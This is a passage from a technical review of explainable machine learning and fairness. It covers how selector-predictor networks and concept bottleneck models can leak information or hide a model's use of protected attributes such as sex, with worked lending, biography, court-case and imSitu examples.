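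A man with a low income and high savings gets −0.25 for sex, and men whose income and savings match get zero, so the average for men is zero. Someone who looked only at group averages would miss the lender's use of sex. A lender that showed only the largest attribution would also give the same explanation as the selector, since income has the largest value for every man and savings for every woman.

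SHAP and LIME explain the score for one chosen answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) showed in *Don't be fooled* that a shortened attribution chart, which keeps only the inputs with the highest attributions, can also make that answer look more likely than it is. They imagine a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital whose notes say "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

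### Disagreement over EVAL-X

EVAL-X exposed L2X's code for digits, but it could miss the omission of sex in the lending case. Given only a man's income, EVAL-X puts the probability of approval at 75% if the income is high and 25% if it is low. The same holds for women's savings. Every approved applicant therefore gets 75% and every refused applicant 25%, so EVAL-X has perfect accuracy and a perfect AUROC, the two measures its creators reported. The omission shows only in the probabilities, which would have been 100% and 0% with a complete explanation.

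This helps explain two results that seem to conflict. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that two simple schemes for encoding the answer can get the best possible EVAL-X scores. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode the answer. But the proof applies to scores based on the average log-probability of the correct answer, which accuracy and AUROC can fail to reflect.

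Puli and colleagues also define encoding precisely. An explanation encodes if, for some set of shown inputs that occurs in practice,

P(y | shown values, and the selector chose these inputs) ≠ P(y | shown values).

For a high income in the lending case, the left side is 100% for approval and the right side is 75%. The complete explanation, which includes sex, passes this test because both sides are 100%.

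Their proof has a second limit that matters when a lender wants short explanations. They studied a rule with the same structure as the lending rule, except that the relevant input gave the right answer only 90% of the time. When explanations could show only one input, the one that hid the deciding input was among those with the best EVAL-X scores. The same explanation got the best score on two other checks, ROAR and FRESH, even with no limit on length. Both measure how well the *unselected* inputs predict the answer.

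Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X and proved that it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every explanation that does. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of movie reviews. But an explanation that always shows the same useless input doesn't encode, so STRIPE-X ranks it above one that leaves out only sex. A lender would need to consider predictive value separately.

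Checks that delete words from a text can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a movie-review classifier in a program that recognised partly deleted reviews and changed the classifier's confidence on them. For explanations based on the classifier's attention weights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. The study of gendered sentences used comprehensiveness as one of its measures.

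### REAL-X and the leakage that remains

REAL-X trains its predictor on randomly masked records, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to choose inputs that help this predictor. Because the masks are random, the predictor never learns to infer the label from which inputs the selector chose. This explains REAL-X's better results on digits and simulated data, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation will include sex.

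For the man with a high income and low savings, showing income alone gives the correct answer a probability of 75%, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, and the penalty is λ. Showing sex as well reduces the loss to zero but raises the penalty to 2λ. REAL-X therefore shows sex if λ is below 0.29 and leaves it out if λ is higher. A lender that raised the penalty to get shorter explanations could remove sex from them without intending to.

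In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) developed a more general test for leakage. They proved that the choice of inputs reveals nothing extra only if its probability depends solely on the values shown, not on the answer or any hidden value. For a problem with ten yes-or-no inputs and all 1,024 combinations equally likely, they then estimated the highest accuracy that explanations of each length could reach without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit, so all four must leak.

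REAL-X can leak because its selector reads every input before choosing which to show. In the lending case, an explanation that shows one input without leakage has to choose that input without first reading the inputs, and can match at most 75% of past decisions. With a penalty slightly above 0.29, REAL-X shows income for men and savings for women whenever income and savings differ, and its predictor matches 100% of past decisions. The predictor has not learned a code for the selector's choices, but the selector can still lead it to the right answer by choosing which input to reveal.

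Oosterhuis and colleagues propose an alternative, SUWR, which reveals inputs one step at a time. The selector makes its first choice without seeing any values, bases each later choice only on values already shown, and cannot hide an input once it has been shown. In the lending case, to match every decision with the fewest inputs on average, SUWR would have to show sex first, then income for men or savings for women, so sex would appear in every explanation.

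On simulated data in which one input determined the formula, SUWR always showed that input and had the highest AUROC of the five methods, between 0.81 and 0.90. The researchers suggest that leakage makes the other methods more likely to overfit their training data. However, a fifth of the inputs SUWR showed on one dataset were irrelevant. SUWR also takes more computation because it runs the selector at every step.

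Preventing leakage can also make a model less accurate for one group. If the lender allowed SUWR only one input, the network could show income for everyone. It would then apply the same criterion to both sexes, but it would match every past decision about men and only half of those about women, which is no better than chance. Showing savings for everyone would reverse the imbalance.

### Hide&Seek and switch features

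The 2021 proof about omitted inputs requires each branch of a rule to use different inputs. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended it to any "switch feature", an input that matters only through the category its value falls into. Sex is a switch feature in the earlier example of a lender that sets a higher income threshold for women. Both groups' decisions depend on income, so the choice between inputs cannot reveal sex. But the network can show sex for women, hide it for men, and treat a blank as "male".

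Ellinson and colleagues proved that networks trained in the usual way can improve their score by hiding a switch feature for everyone in its largest category. If 70% of applicants were men, the network could leave sex out of 70% of explanations without losing accuracy. Only women would learn that their sex counted. The explanations would be unequal in content, although the difference could benefit women if it gave them evidence for a complaint.

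Their own method, Hide&Seek, still trains the two networks together but replaces hidden inputs with values drawn at random from the data instead of a fixed blank. It also mixes real and random values in varying proportions, which makes training faster. They tested it on simulated data where the switch feature split cases evenly and always mattered. Over 20 runs per dataset, INVASE typically identified the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek had medians of 100%. Post-hoc methods can miss a switch feature too. In a single run on each of the three datasets, SHAP identified it in 81% of cases and LIME in 18%.

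Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, whereas Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks. Their experiments are compatible. Both found that REAL-X always showed the deciding input in the simulated data, but Oosterhuis and colleagues' 2024 study applied a stricter standard by also testing whether the selector's choices revealed anything else.

Hide&Seek doesn't clearly meet the stricter standard either. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in a simplified version that either keeps each input or replaces it entirely, if the replacements follow the correct distribution given the inputs kept. The predictor then can't distinguish real values from replacements. But the original lending rule is a counterexample. Its inputs are independent, so random draws have the correct distribution. Suppose the predictor approves anyone whose record contains a high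 income. The selector keeps the real income whenever this gives the right answer, as it does for all men and for the half of women whose income and savings match. For the other women, it replaces income with a random value, which gives the right answer half the time.

This network never shows sex and shows at most one input, yet it matches 87.5% of decisions. The limit without leakage is 75%. The argument fails because the selector reads all the inputs before deciding which to keep. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a different way of generating replacements. Their experiments suggest that training usually finds a better solution, but don't guarantee that it will.

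### Tests with protected attributes

The closest test to the lending case also comes from Ellinson and colleagues. They used the records of 30,000 credit card customers and made age the switch feature, but generated the outcomes from formulas so that they would know which inputs mattered. Across the three datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant inputs, INVASE 58% to 80%, and REAL-X 48% to 79%. Between 28% and 39% of the inputs that Hide&Seek named were irrelevant. These figures combine age with the other inputs, so they don't measure how often each method left out age. The test also doesn't show that real lending decisions contain such a switch.

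When the researchers predicted actual defaults instead, INVASE and Hide&Seek had almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.770. A lender comparing them only on predictive performance would have no reason to avoid INVASE, even though it is more likely to omit a switch feature.

*Approaching Machine Learning Fairness through Adversarial Network* (2019) uses a selector and predictor to make predictions depend less on a sensitive feature. It trains the two networks against each other so that the selector favours inputs unrelated to that feature. This addresses proxies among the inputs shown to the predictor, but the selector reads the full record, so its choices could still carry information about a person's group. A researcher could test for this by trying to predict each person's group from the list of selected inputs, without the inputs' values. In the constructed lending case, that prediction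 would always be correct.

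## Biographies and court cases: rationale models compared with post-hoc explanations

A rationale model, or selector-predictor network, passes only part of each text to its predictor, so it may make more mistakes about some groups than a classifier that uses the whole text. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) compared three rationale models with ordinary classifiers that they explained after training.

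### The two tasks and the models

The first task was to identify a person's occupation from a short biography. The data, from *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), are 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, with 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for tuning and testing. The training data include 1,090 male and 190 female surgeons, and 152 male and 1,486 female nurses. For 100 biographies, annotators marked the words that justified the occupation.

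The second task was to predict which of five articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, given the facts of the case. Brandl and colleagues used 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, 500 of them for testing. They compared cases against Eastern European states, which made up 80% of the training data, with cases against other states.

The ordinary classifier was a version of the language model RoBERTa, trained on the full texts. The researchers explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network and divides the credit among the words. Each rationale model instead selects a fixed number of words, or whole paragraphs in the court cases.

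- The basic model has only a selector and a predictor.
- 3-Player adds an opponent that tries to predict the answer from the text left over, which pushes the selector to leave out nothing useful.
- Rationale-to-Attention (R2A) adds a predictor that receives all the words, weighted by the selector's scores, and trains the main predictor to perform as well as this one.

The researchers also tried five ways of making the ordinary classifier fairer. One repeats examples from under-represented groups, and another replaces names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones. A third, GroupDRO, also repeats examples and gives more weight to the group with larger errors. The other two need no group labels. Spectral decoupling penalises confident predictions, and debiased focal loss penalises the classifier when a second network can easily predict that the classifier will be right.

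### Accuracy for each group

Brandl and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which for each occupation is

F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m)

where c is the number of people the model correctly assigns to the occupation, w the number it wrongly assigns to it, and m the number it misses. They averaged F1 over the five occupations or articles, and defined the gap as the difference between two groups' averages. Unlike a demographic parity gap, this compares accuracy. Scores below are out of 100, and rounding affects some gaps.

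| Model | Men | Women | Gap | Eastern European states | Other states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 0.2 |
| Basic rationale model | 82.2 | 83.9 | 1.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 0.6 |
| 3-Player | 81.8 | 85.0 | 3.1 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 2.5 |
| R2A | 82.4 | 85.4 | 3.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 0.8 |

The paper states that all the rationale models compromise fairness, as measured by the gap, on both datasets. But the basic model's gap on the biographies is 1.7, which is smaller than the ordinary classifier's. Elsewhere the paper correctly states that two of the three models widen this gap.

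However, the gap shrank because the basic model's score fell for both groups, by 3.6 points for women and 3.3 for men. With the three rationale models, the worse-off group's score fell from 85.5 to between 81.8 and 82.4 on the biographies, and from 83.1 to between 80.8 and 82.6 on the court cases. Judged by this score rather than the gap, all three models were less fair on both datasets.

Spectral decoupling shows the opposite trade-off on the court cases. It widened the gap from 0.2 to 2.9 points but raised the scores to 84.2 for Eastern European states and 87.1 for other states. None of the fairness methods narrowed the gap on the court cases. On the biographies, spectral decoupling narrowed it to 1.0 points and debiased focal loss narrowed it to 1.9, while the other three methods widened it.

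The rationale models did not clearly give better explanations in return. On the biographies, they selected 44% to 51% of the words that annotators had marked, compared with 52% for LRP. On the court cases, they scored 51% to 57%, compared with 49% for LRP, although the reference paragraphs there were extracted automatically. The researchers also tested how well the selected text supported the predictions of a separate, larger classifier, and the rationale models scored lower than LRP on both datasets. They did not report either measure by group, so the results don't show whether the explanations served men and women equally well. A selector's choices can also carry hidden information, even though the paper calls these models "faithful by design".

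### Seeds and test size

Brandl and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds and averaged the three that did best on the tuning data. On the biographies, the gaps had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points. The 3-Player model's gap was 1.1 points wider than the ordinary classifier's, about one standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Men's scores fell by more than three standard errors for every rationale model. Leaving out two seeds probably makes the results look more stable than they are.

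The standard deviations also don't account for chance in which biographies ended up in the test set. On the 1,000 tuning biographies, the ordinary classifier scored 90.9 for men and 86.2 for women, a gap of 4.7 points. On the test biographies, women led by 2.0 points. This 6.7-point swing is larger than any difference between the models' gaps. All three rationale models had wider gaps than the ordinary classifier on the tuning data, between 4.8 and 6.0 points, but women were the worse-off group there.

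Classifying just a few people differently can cause such swings. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, it contains about 19 male nurses. Suppose a model recognises 14 of them and makes no other mistakes about male nurses. Missing one more would lower their F1 from 85 to 81, and the average for men by 0.7 points. The court data include even smaller groups. Only 31 of the 3,500 training cases concern property rights in states outside Eastern Europe, which suggests about four in the test set. Missing one of those four would lower the score for those states by almost 3 points, more than the entire increase in 3-Player's gap.

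The researchers conclude that fairness and explainability are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does not improve the other. But with nine models and gaps this uncertain, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Female surgeons and male nurses

The overall gap between men and women also understates the gaps within occupations. Brandl and colleagues found that scores for female surgeons and male nurses were up to 25% lower than for male surgeons and female nurses. These shortfalls partly cancel in the averages. For example, if men scored 20 points lower than women as nurses, women scored 15 points lower than men as surgeons, and the other occupations showed no difference, the overall gap would be only 1 point.

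Restricting the input to a few words might hurt these two groups most, though the study did not test this. In the training data, female nurses outnumber female surgeons 7.8 to 1, so "she" is strong evidence for "nurse". Suppose a female surgeon's biography also contains three independent clues, each of which triples the odds of "surgeon" over "nurse".

| Text the predictor receives | Female surgeon | Male surgeon |
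|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and three clues | 3.5 to 1 for surgeon | 194 to 1 for surgeon |
| Pronoun and one clue | 2.6 to 1 for nurse | 22 to 1 for surgeon |

The predictor gets both people right with the full text, but only the man right with one clue. The same reasoning applies to male nurses, whose biographies may be especially hard to shorten. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* notes that nurses' and physicians' biographies often lack distinctive keywords. The argument depends on the selector keeping the pronoun. If it dropped "she" and kept one good clue, the prediction could become fairer.

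### What attributions showed about gendered words

In a control experiment, Brandl and colleagues removed all male psychologists and nurses and all female surgeons, dentists and physicians from the training data. A model could then use a person's sex to narrow down their occupation. The table gives F1 scores for the ordinary classifier and four of the fairness methods.

| Method | Men | Women | Gap | Male nurses | Female surgeons |
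|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 45.9 | 34.6 | 11.3 | 0 | 14.8 |
| GroupDRO | 53.5 | 60.6 | 7.1 | 0 | 48.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 48.7 | 50.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 38.7 |
| Debiased focal loss | 45.7 | 47.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Neutral wording | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.4 | 61.5 | 69.1 |

LRP showed that the ordinary classifier used the shortcut. "Mrs." and "she" were among the five words that counted most towards "nurse" for female nurses, and "he" counted most against it for male nurses. "She" and "her" counted against "surgeon" for female surgeons. The same pattern appeared with spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss, even though their overall gaps were only 1.8 points. In this case, a post-hoc explanation revealed unfairness that the overall gap did not, although the scores for male nurses would have revealed it too.

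This was an easy test for an explanation because the shortcut consisted of a few obvious words, but gender can also be present in less obvious words. On the original biographies, a separate classifier could identify gender from the ordinary model's internal representations 93% of the time. Neutral wording cut its accuracy to 65%, but the gap between men and women on the test set rose to 4.2 points, the widest of any method.

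### Limiting gendered words in a rationale

The control did not include rationale models, so it does not show whether a selector would have chosen "she". He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, found that an ordinary selector keeps information about gender. They used 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions. A classifier could identify gender from the selected words as well as from the full text, with an F1 of 0.98 for both. This is less surprising because the researchers set the selector to keep about 70% of the words.

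Deleting every gendered word can remove useful information. He et al. give the example of a congressman who is good at singing. Without the word "congressman", a classifier might misclassify him as a singer. Their method therefore discourages the use of gendered words without banning it.

1. They train one selector-predictor network to predict gender. If its selector chooses a word with probability p, the word's bias energy is −ln(1 − p), so words that reveal gender score highly.
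2. They train a second network to predict the profession. Each word has a task energy, calculated in the same way from this network's selector.
3. If a word's bias energy exceeds a threshold A, they add a penalty equal to its task energy plus the amount by which its bias energy exceeds A.

The first network stays fixed while the second trains, so the second can reduce the penalty only by selecting gendered words less often. It still selects a gendered word if leaving it out would increase the prediction loss by more than the penalty for including it.

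The next table compares this method with others. The gap measures how much men and women in the same profession differ in the share whose profession the model predicts correctly. It is the root mean square of these differences across professions. Squaring prevents a shortfall for female surgeons from cancelling one for male nurses.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 81.3% | 18.4 points |
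| Adversarial training | 36.1% | 5.7 points |
| INLP, which removes gender from internal representations | 75.2% | 9.5 points |
| He and colleagues | 79.6% | 5.4 points |

This is much better than any rationale model achieved in Brandl and colleagues' study, but it does not show that rationales alone make predictions fairer. He and colleagues did not report the gap for a rationale model without the penalty, so the improvement may come entirely from the penalty.

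After debiasing, the F1 for identifying gender from the rationale fell from 0.98 to 0.38, measured with a gender classifier trained beforehand. A new classifier trained on the debiased rationales might recover more gender information. Unless the selector's choices reveal gender, dropping "she" from the rationale also keeps the word from influencing the decision, so the explanation is not merely hiding the model's use of gender.

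### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent models are trained to produce an explanation alongside the classification but still use the whole text to classify. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, to match words that annotators had marked. They compared it with an ordinary BERT classifier explained through its attention weights or LIME. The new explanations overlapped far more with the annotators' choices, but the effects on classifying posts about identity groups were mixed. AUROC fell from 0.762 to 0.714 for telling toxic from normal posts that mention these groups, but rose from 0.757 to 0.835 for telling toxic posts that mention them from normal posts that don't.

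Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tested whether explanations were equally plausible for eight groups. They trained RoBERTa to predict the words annotators had marked as well as the label, then explained it with Integrated Gradients. This raised average plausibility from 0.55 to 0.58 but narrowed the gap between the groups with the most and least plausible explanations only from 0.058 to 0.052. Training without the marked words, but against an adversary that tried to identify the group, narrowed the gap to 0.036. Small differences here may be unreliable, because the paper reports plain RoBERTa's accuracy as 69.2% in one comparison and 74.8% in another.

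*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses the human rights cases to test a debiasing method based on stereotypes about warmth and competence. Over five seeds, the average demographic parity gap barely changed, from 14.9 to 15.6 points for gender and from 11.9 to 11.7 for ethnicity. SHAP explanations became less faithful in every run. Keeping only the top 5% of words changed the predicted probability by an average of 17.0 points after debiasing, compared with 12.8 before. Debiasing improved F1 by 1.4 points with one seed but lowered it by 1.4 on average over five, which shows that results from a few runs can mislead.

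High faithfulness scores don't guarantee that lawyers can use an explanation. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, asked a legal expert to judge passages that two post-hoc methods had extracted from ten human rights cases. In nine cases, the passages from one method neither supported the finding of a violation nor sufficed to establish it. The same was true in seven cases for the other method, which had the best faithfulness scores (sufficiency and comprehensiveness). Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second expert, asked to extract reasons by hand, mostly chose whole paragraphs. Brandl and colleagues' rationale models also select whole paragraphs in court cases, which avoids the fragments. However, Namazov and colleagues did not test jointly trained models or compare groups.

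## Image classifiers that predict through named concepts

A rationale model explains a decision by pointing to part of the input. This works less well for photographs, because a patch of pixels seldom explains anything on its own. A concept bottleneck model instead scores an image for concepts that people have named, such as "stove" or "necktie", and a second component predicts the answer from those scores alone. The scores can still carry information about gender even if no concept on the list mentions it.

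### Three ways to train the two parts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary neural networks into concept models by resizing one layer to have a unit for each concept. They used 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 bird species. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that score and get a new prediction.

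The two parts can learn in three ways.

- **Independent:** one part learns to score the concepts, while the other learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the first part learns to score the concepts, and the second then learns from those scores.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising prediction error + λ × concept error.

When λ is small, joint training can distort a concept's score if this improves the prediction. On the bird data, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, the sequential model 24.3%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Some of the joint model's advantage over the sequential model may come from information that the concepts don't name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a joint model with a single concept outperformed a model given the concept's true value, while independent and sequential models only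 matched the model given the true value.

### What soft scores carry

A concept score can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a number such as 0.8). In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that soft scores can leak information even under sequential training. They trained a model with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The right answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network did so from the two soft scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was possible because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs among the other digits.

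The same thing can happen with gender. Suppose six photographs all show a person with a stove and a pan.

| Person | "Stove" score | "Pan" score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Woman | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Woman | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Man | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Man | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Man | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Hard scores with a cut-off of 0.5 would be identical for all six photographs. With soft scores, someone who saw only the "stove" column could guess the gender correctly for at most four people. With both columns, they could get all six right, because "stove" scores higher than "pan" for every woman and lower for every man. A predictor that subtracts one score from the other could label the women "cooking" and the men "frying", while the explanation for every photograph would list a stove and a pan. The explanation would hide the model's use of gender, even though neither concept has anything to do with gender.

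With more concepts, each score can reveal much less about gender while the scores together still predict it. Suppose men's and women's scores differ by an average of 0.2 standard deviations on each of 100 concepts, and the scores are normally distributed and independent within each gender. The best guess of someone's gender from one score is right 54% of the time. Combining all 100 scores separates the genders by 0.2 × √100, or 2 standard deviations, and the best guess is right 84% of the time. Someone who checked the concepts one by one would find little to worry about, and deleting ten of them would only reduce the accuracy to 83%.

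### Whether hard scores solve the problem

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, simulated a concept unrelated to the answer. Soft scores still predicted the answer with 86% accuracy, while hard scores did no better than guessing. The paper concludes that hard scores prevent leakage completely, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) likewise holds that hard models have no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues were more cautious. They created 100 meaningless concepts by dividing images at random, and predicted whether digits were odd or even with 92.4% accuracy from soft scores and 78.3% from hard ones.

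The disagreement is partly about definitions. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the true concepts, ĉ the model's scores and H the remaining uncertainty. It measures how much the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts. Hard scores that are always correct reveal nothing extra, so they don't leak.

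However, correct scores can still reveal gender if the concepts are proxies for it, as "blouse" is. Hard (yes-or-no) scores can also reveal gender through their errors. If a model misses stoves more often in photographs of men than of women, a "no" for a picture that contains a stove is evidence that the person is a man.

### Bias amplification

Researchers can examine a model's predictions to find out whether it uses gender. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure for this called bias amplification. It compares a model with its data, so it differs from the amplification that occurs when an explanation exaggerates a model's unfairness.

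1. Train a classifier, called an attacker, to guess each person's gender from the model's predictions.
2. Corrupt the true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and train another attacker on those.
3. Subtract the second attacker's accuracy from the first's.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of women, 60 cooking and 40 repairing something, and 100 of men, 40 cooking and 60 repairing. A model labels 70 women and 30 men as cooking. It wrongly labels 10 women as cooking and 10 men as repairing, so it is 90% accurate. Guessing each person's gender from the model's label, "woman" for cooking and "man" for repairing, is right 70% of the time. If the same number of mistakes were random, the model would on average label 58 women and 42 men as cooking, and the guess would be right 58% of the time. The bias amplification is the difference, 70 − 58 = 12 percentage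 points.

Bias amplification measures only the bias that a model adds to what is already in its data. If 60% of women and 40% of men in the data are labeled as cooking, a perfectly accurate model would have no bias amplification but would still have a demographic parity gap of 20 points.

Wang and colleagues applied it to imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities. An attacker could guess gender with 76.9% accuracy from an ordinary network's outputs, compared with 56.5% from labels that were as inaccurate as those outputs, a bias amplification of 20.5 points. When they balanced the data so that each activity had as many men as women, the amplification was 21.6 points. They suggest that networks rely on unlabelled features of the photographs. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women, a network may treat a child as evidence of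 cooking.

### Concept models compared with an ordinary network

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a concept layer reduces this bias, using 20,792 imSitu photographs of people doing 200 activities. The gender labels came from words such as "man" and "aunt" in the dataset's descriptions. Men and women were almost equally common overall, but on average 61.5% of the people in each activity were the same gender.

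All the models used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to score how well a text matches an image. The language model GPT-3 generated a list of things to look for in each activity, and filtering left 1,976 concepts, most of them objects or places. CLIP gave each photograph a soft score for each concept, and a single layer learned to predict the activity from these scores. The ordinary network learned to predict the activity directly from CLIP's image features. A third model required no further training and chose the activity whose name best matched the photograph, according to CLIP's scores.

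| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 30.7% | 7.1 |
| Ordinary network | 44.1% | 8.7 |
| Ordinary network, adversarial debiasing | 42.8% | 7.2 |
| Concept model, sparse weights | 41.5% | 8.2 |
| Concept model, sparse weights, adversarial debiasing | 40.1% | 6.9 |
| Concept model, top-k concepts | 43.4% | 7.8 |
| Concept model, top-k concepts, adversarial debiasing | 42.7% | 6.3 |

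The basic concept model reduced bias amplification by only half a point and was 2.6 points less accurate. The published averages include no measure of variation between runs, so the reduction may not be real. In Wang and colleagues' study, the attacker's accuracy on imSitu outputs typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues' much higher bias figures are not directly comparable, partly because their attacker received the network's raw scores for every activity, while Tong and colleagues used only the predicted activity.

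There is a mathematical reason why the concept layer hides so little. CLIP describes an image with a list of numbers e, 512 of them in the standard version of the model used here. Each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the full set of scores is

s = T e

where each row of T represents one concept. If T has at least 512 independent rows, a predictor can recover e exactly from s, including whatever e reveals about gender. The names of the concepts make no difference. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for concepts chosen at random. If a straight boundary can separate the classes in the original features, it can very probably still do so in the scores once the number of concepts is comparable to the number of features. The proposed remedy is to arrange the concepts in a hierarchy, so that each decision uses only a small set of them.

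In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model correctly labelled a photograph "frying", and the concepts that contributed most were sensible, such as a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the top eight, and without those 307 the model predicted "cooking". Someone who read only the top of the list would have seen a plausible explanation that omitted the contributions that changed the answer. The example doesn't show that gender was among the omitted concepts, but it shows that gender could affect a prediction through small contributions that a short explanation leaves out.

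### Using fewer concepts

Tong and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the number of concepts. The first was a sparsity penalty, which pushes the weights connecting concepts to activities towards zero. They trained 15 models with different settings. Sparser models generally amplified bias less, but they were also less accurate. Accuracy was close to the ordinary network's with about 804 concepts per activity and fell to around 12% with 31.

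The second was to keep only the k highest concept scores for each photograph and set the rest to zero. With 30 concepts, this model was 37.5% accurate, far better than the sparse one, probably because the top-k filter can use different concepts for different photographs, while sparsity fixes a short list for each activity. With 1,000 concepts, accuracy approached the ordinary network's and bias amplification was lower, but the explanation was too long to read. The filter can also introduce a new form of leakage, because the selection of concepts may itself reveal gender, as in a selector-predictor network.

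Rounding the scores into coarse steps helped slightly when the model used many concepts and made no significant difference when it used few. Rounding and the two limits on concepts don't require gender labels, so they can be used on datasets that don't record gender.

### Removing concepts linked to gender

To find proxies for gender, the researchers trained the concept model to predict it and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. "A necktie" and "a football" predicted men, and "a blouse" and "a nurse" predicted women. But "clay" and "a mat" also predicted men, and "a goal" and "a mixer" predicted women, which would be hard to guess from the names.

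The researchers then removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated most biased. After retraining, the concept model was no fairer. The researchers suggest that it had learned to get the same information from the remaining concepts. Keeping the old weights and setting concepts to zero only at test time worked slightly better. This reduced bias amplification by 0.3 points for the 46 concepts and by 0.5 points for the 50 that best predicted gender, but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

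Retraining can work if it also changes what the model has to gain from the shortcut. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, use the scores of the removed concepts to reweight the training images. In effect, each image receives the weight

share expected if concept and label were unrelated ÷ actual share.

Suppose half the photographs show a blouse and half show cooking. If the two were unrelated, 25% of photographs would show both. If 40% do, the method gives each of those photographs a weight of 0.625, and gives each of the 10% that show cooking without a blouse a weight of 2.5. The blouse then no longer predicts cooking, so reconstructing the blouse from other concepts doesn't improve the model's predictions. The method also alters images to break the association. On datasets with known shortcuts, it improved accuracy for the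 worst-served group by up to 26%.

The choice of concepts to remove also matters. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that finds suspect concepts from their effect on a classifier's decisions, without gender labels. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, suppressing these concepts raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 10.4 points. The concepts correlated only weakly with gender, so a list of concepts that look gendered would probably have missed them.

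### Adversarial debiasing

Tong and colleagues' most effective remedy was to train the models against an adversary that guessed gender from their output. This reduced bias amplification by 1.3 to 1.6 points in all three models, but it also lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

The paper highlights a 28% reduction in bias amplification, from 8.7 points for the ordinary network to 6.3 for the debiased top-k model. Most of that reduction came from the debiasing, which alone brought the ordinary network down to 7.2 points, with almost the same accuracy as the debiased top-k model. The concept layer and filter account for the further reduction of about 13%, from 7.2 to 6.3.

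A concept model should at least let people see what debiasing changed. For "frying", concepts clearly associated with frying contributed more after debiasing, and concepts that could also suggest other activities, such as "a kitchen timer", contributed less. But some of the largest weight changes were for concepts unrelated to frying, so the concept names don't fully explain how the model became fairer.

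### The dispute over benign leakage

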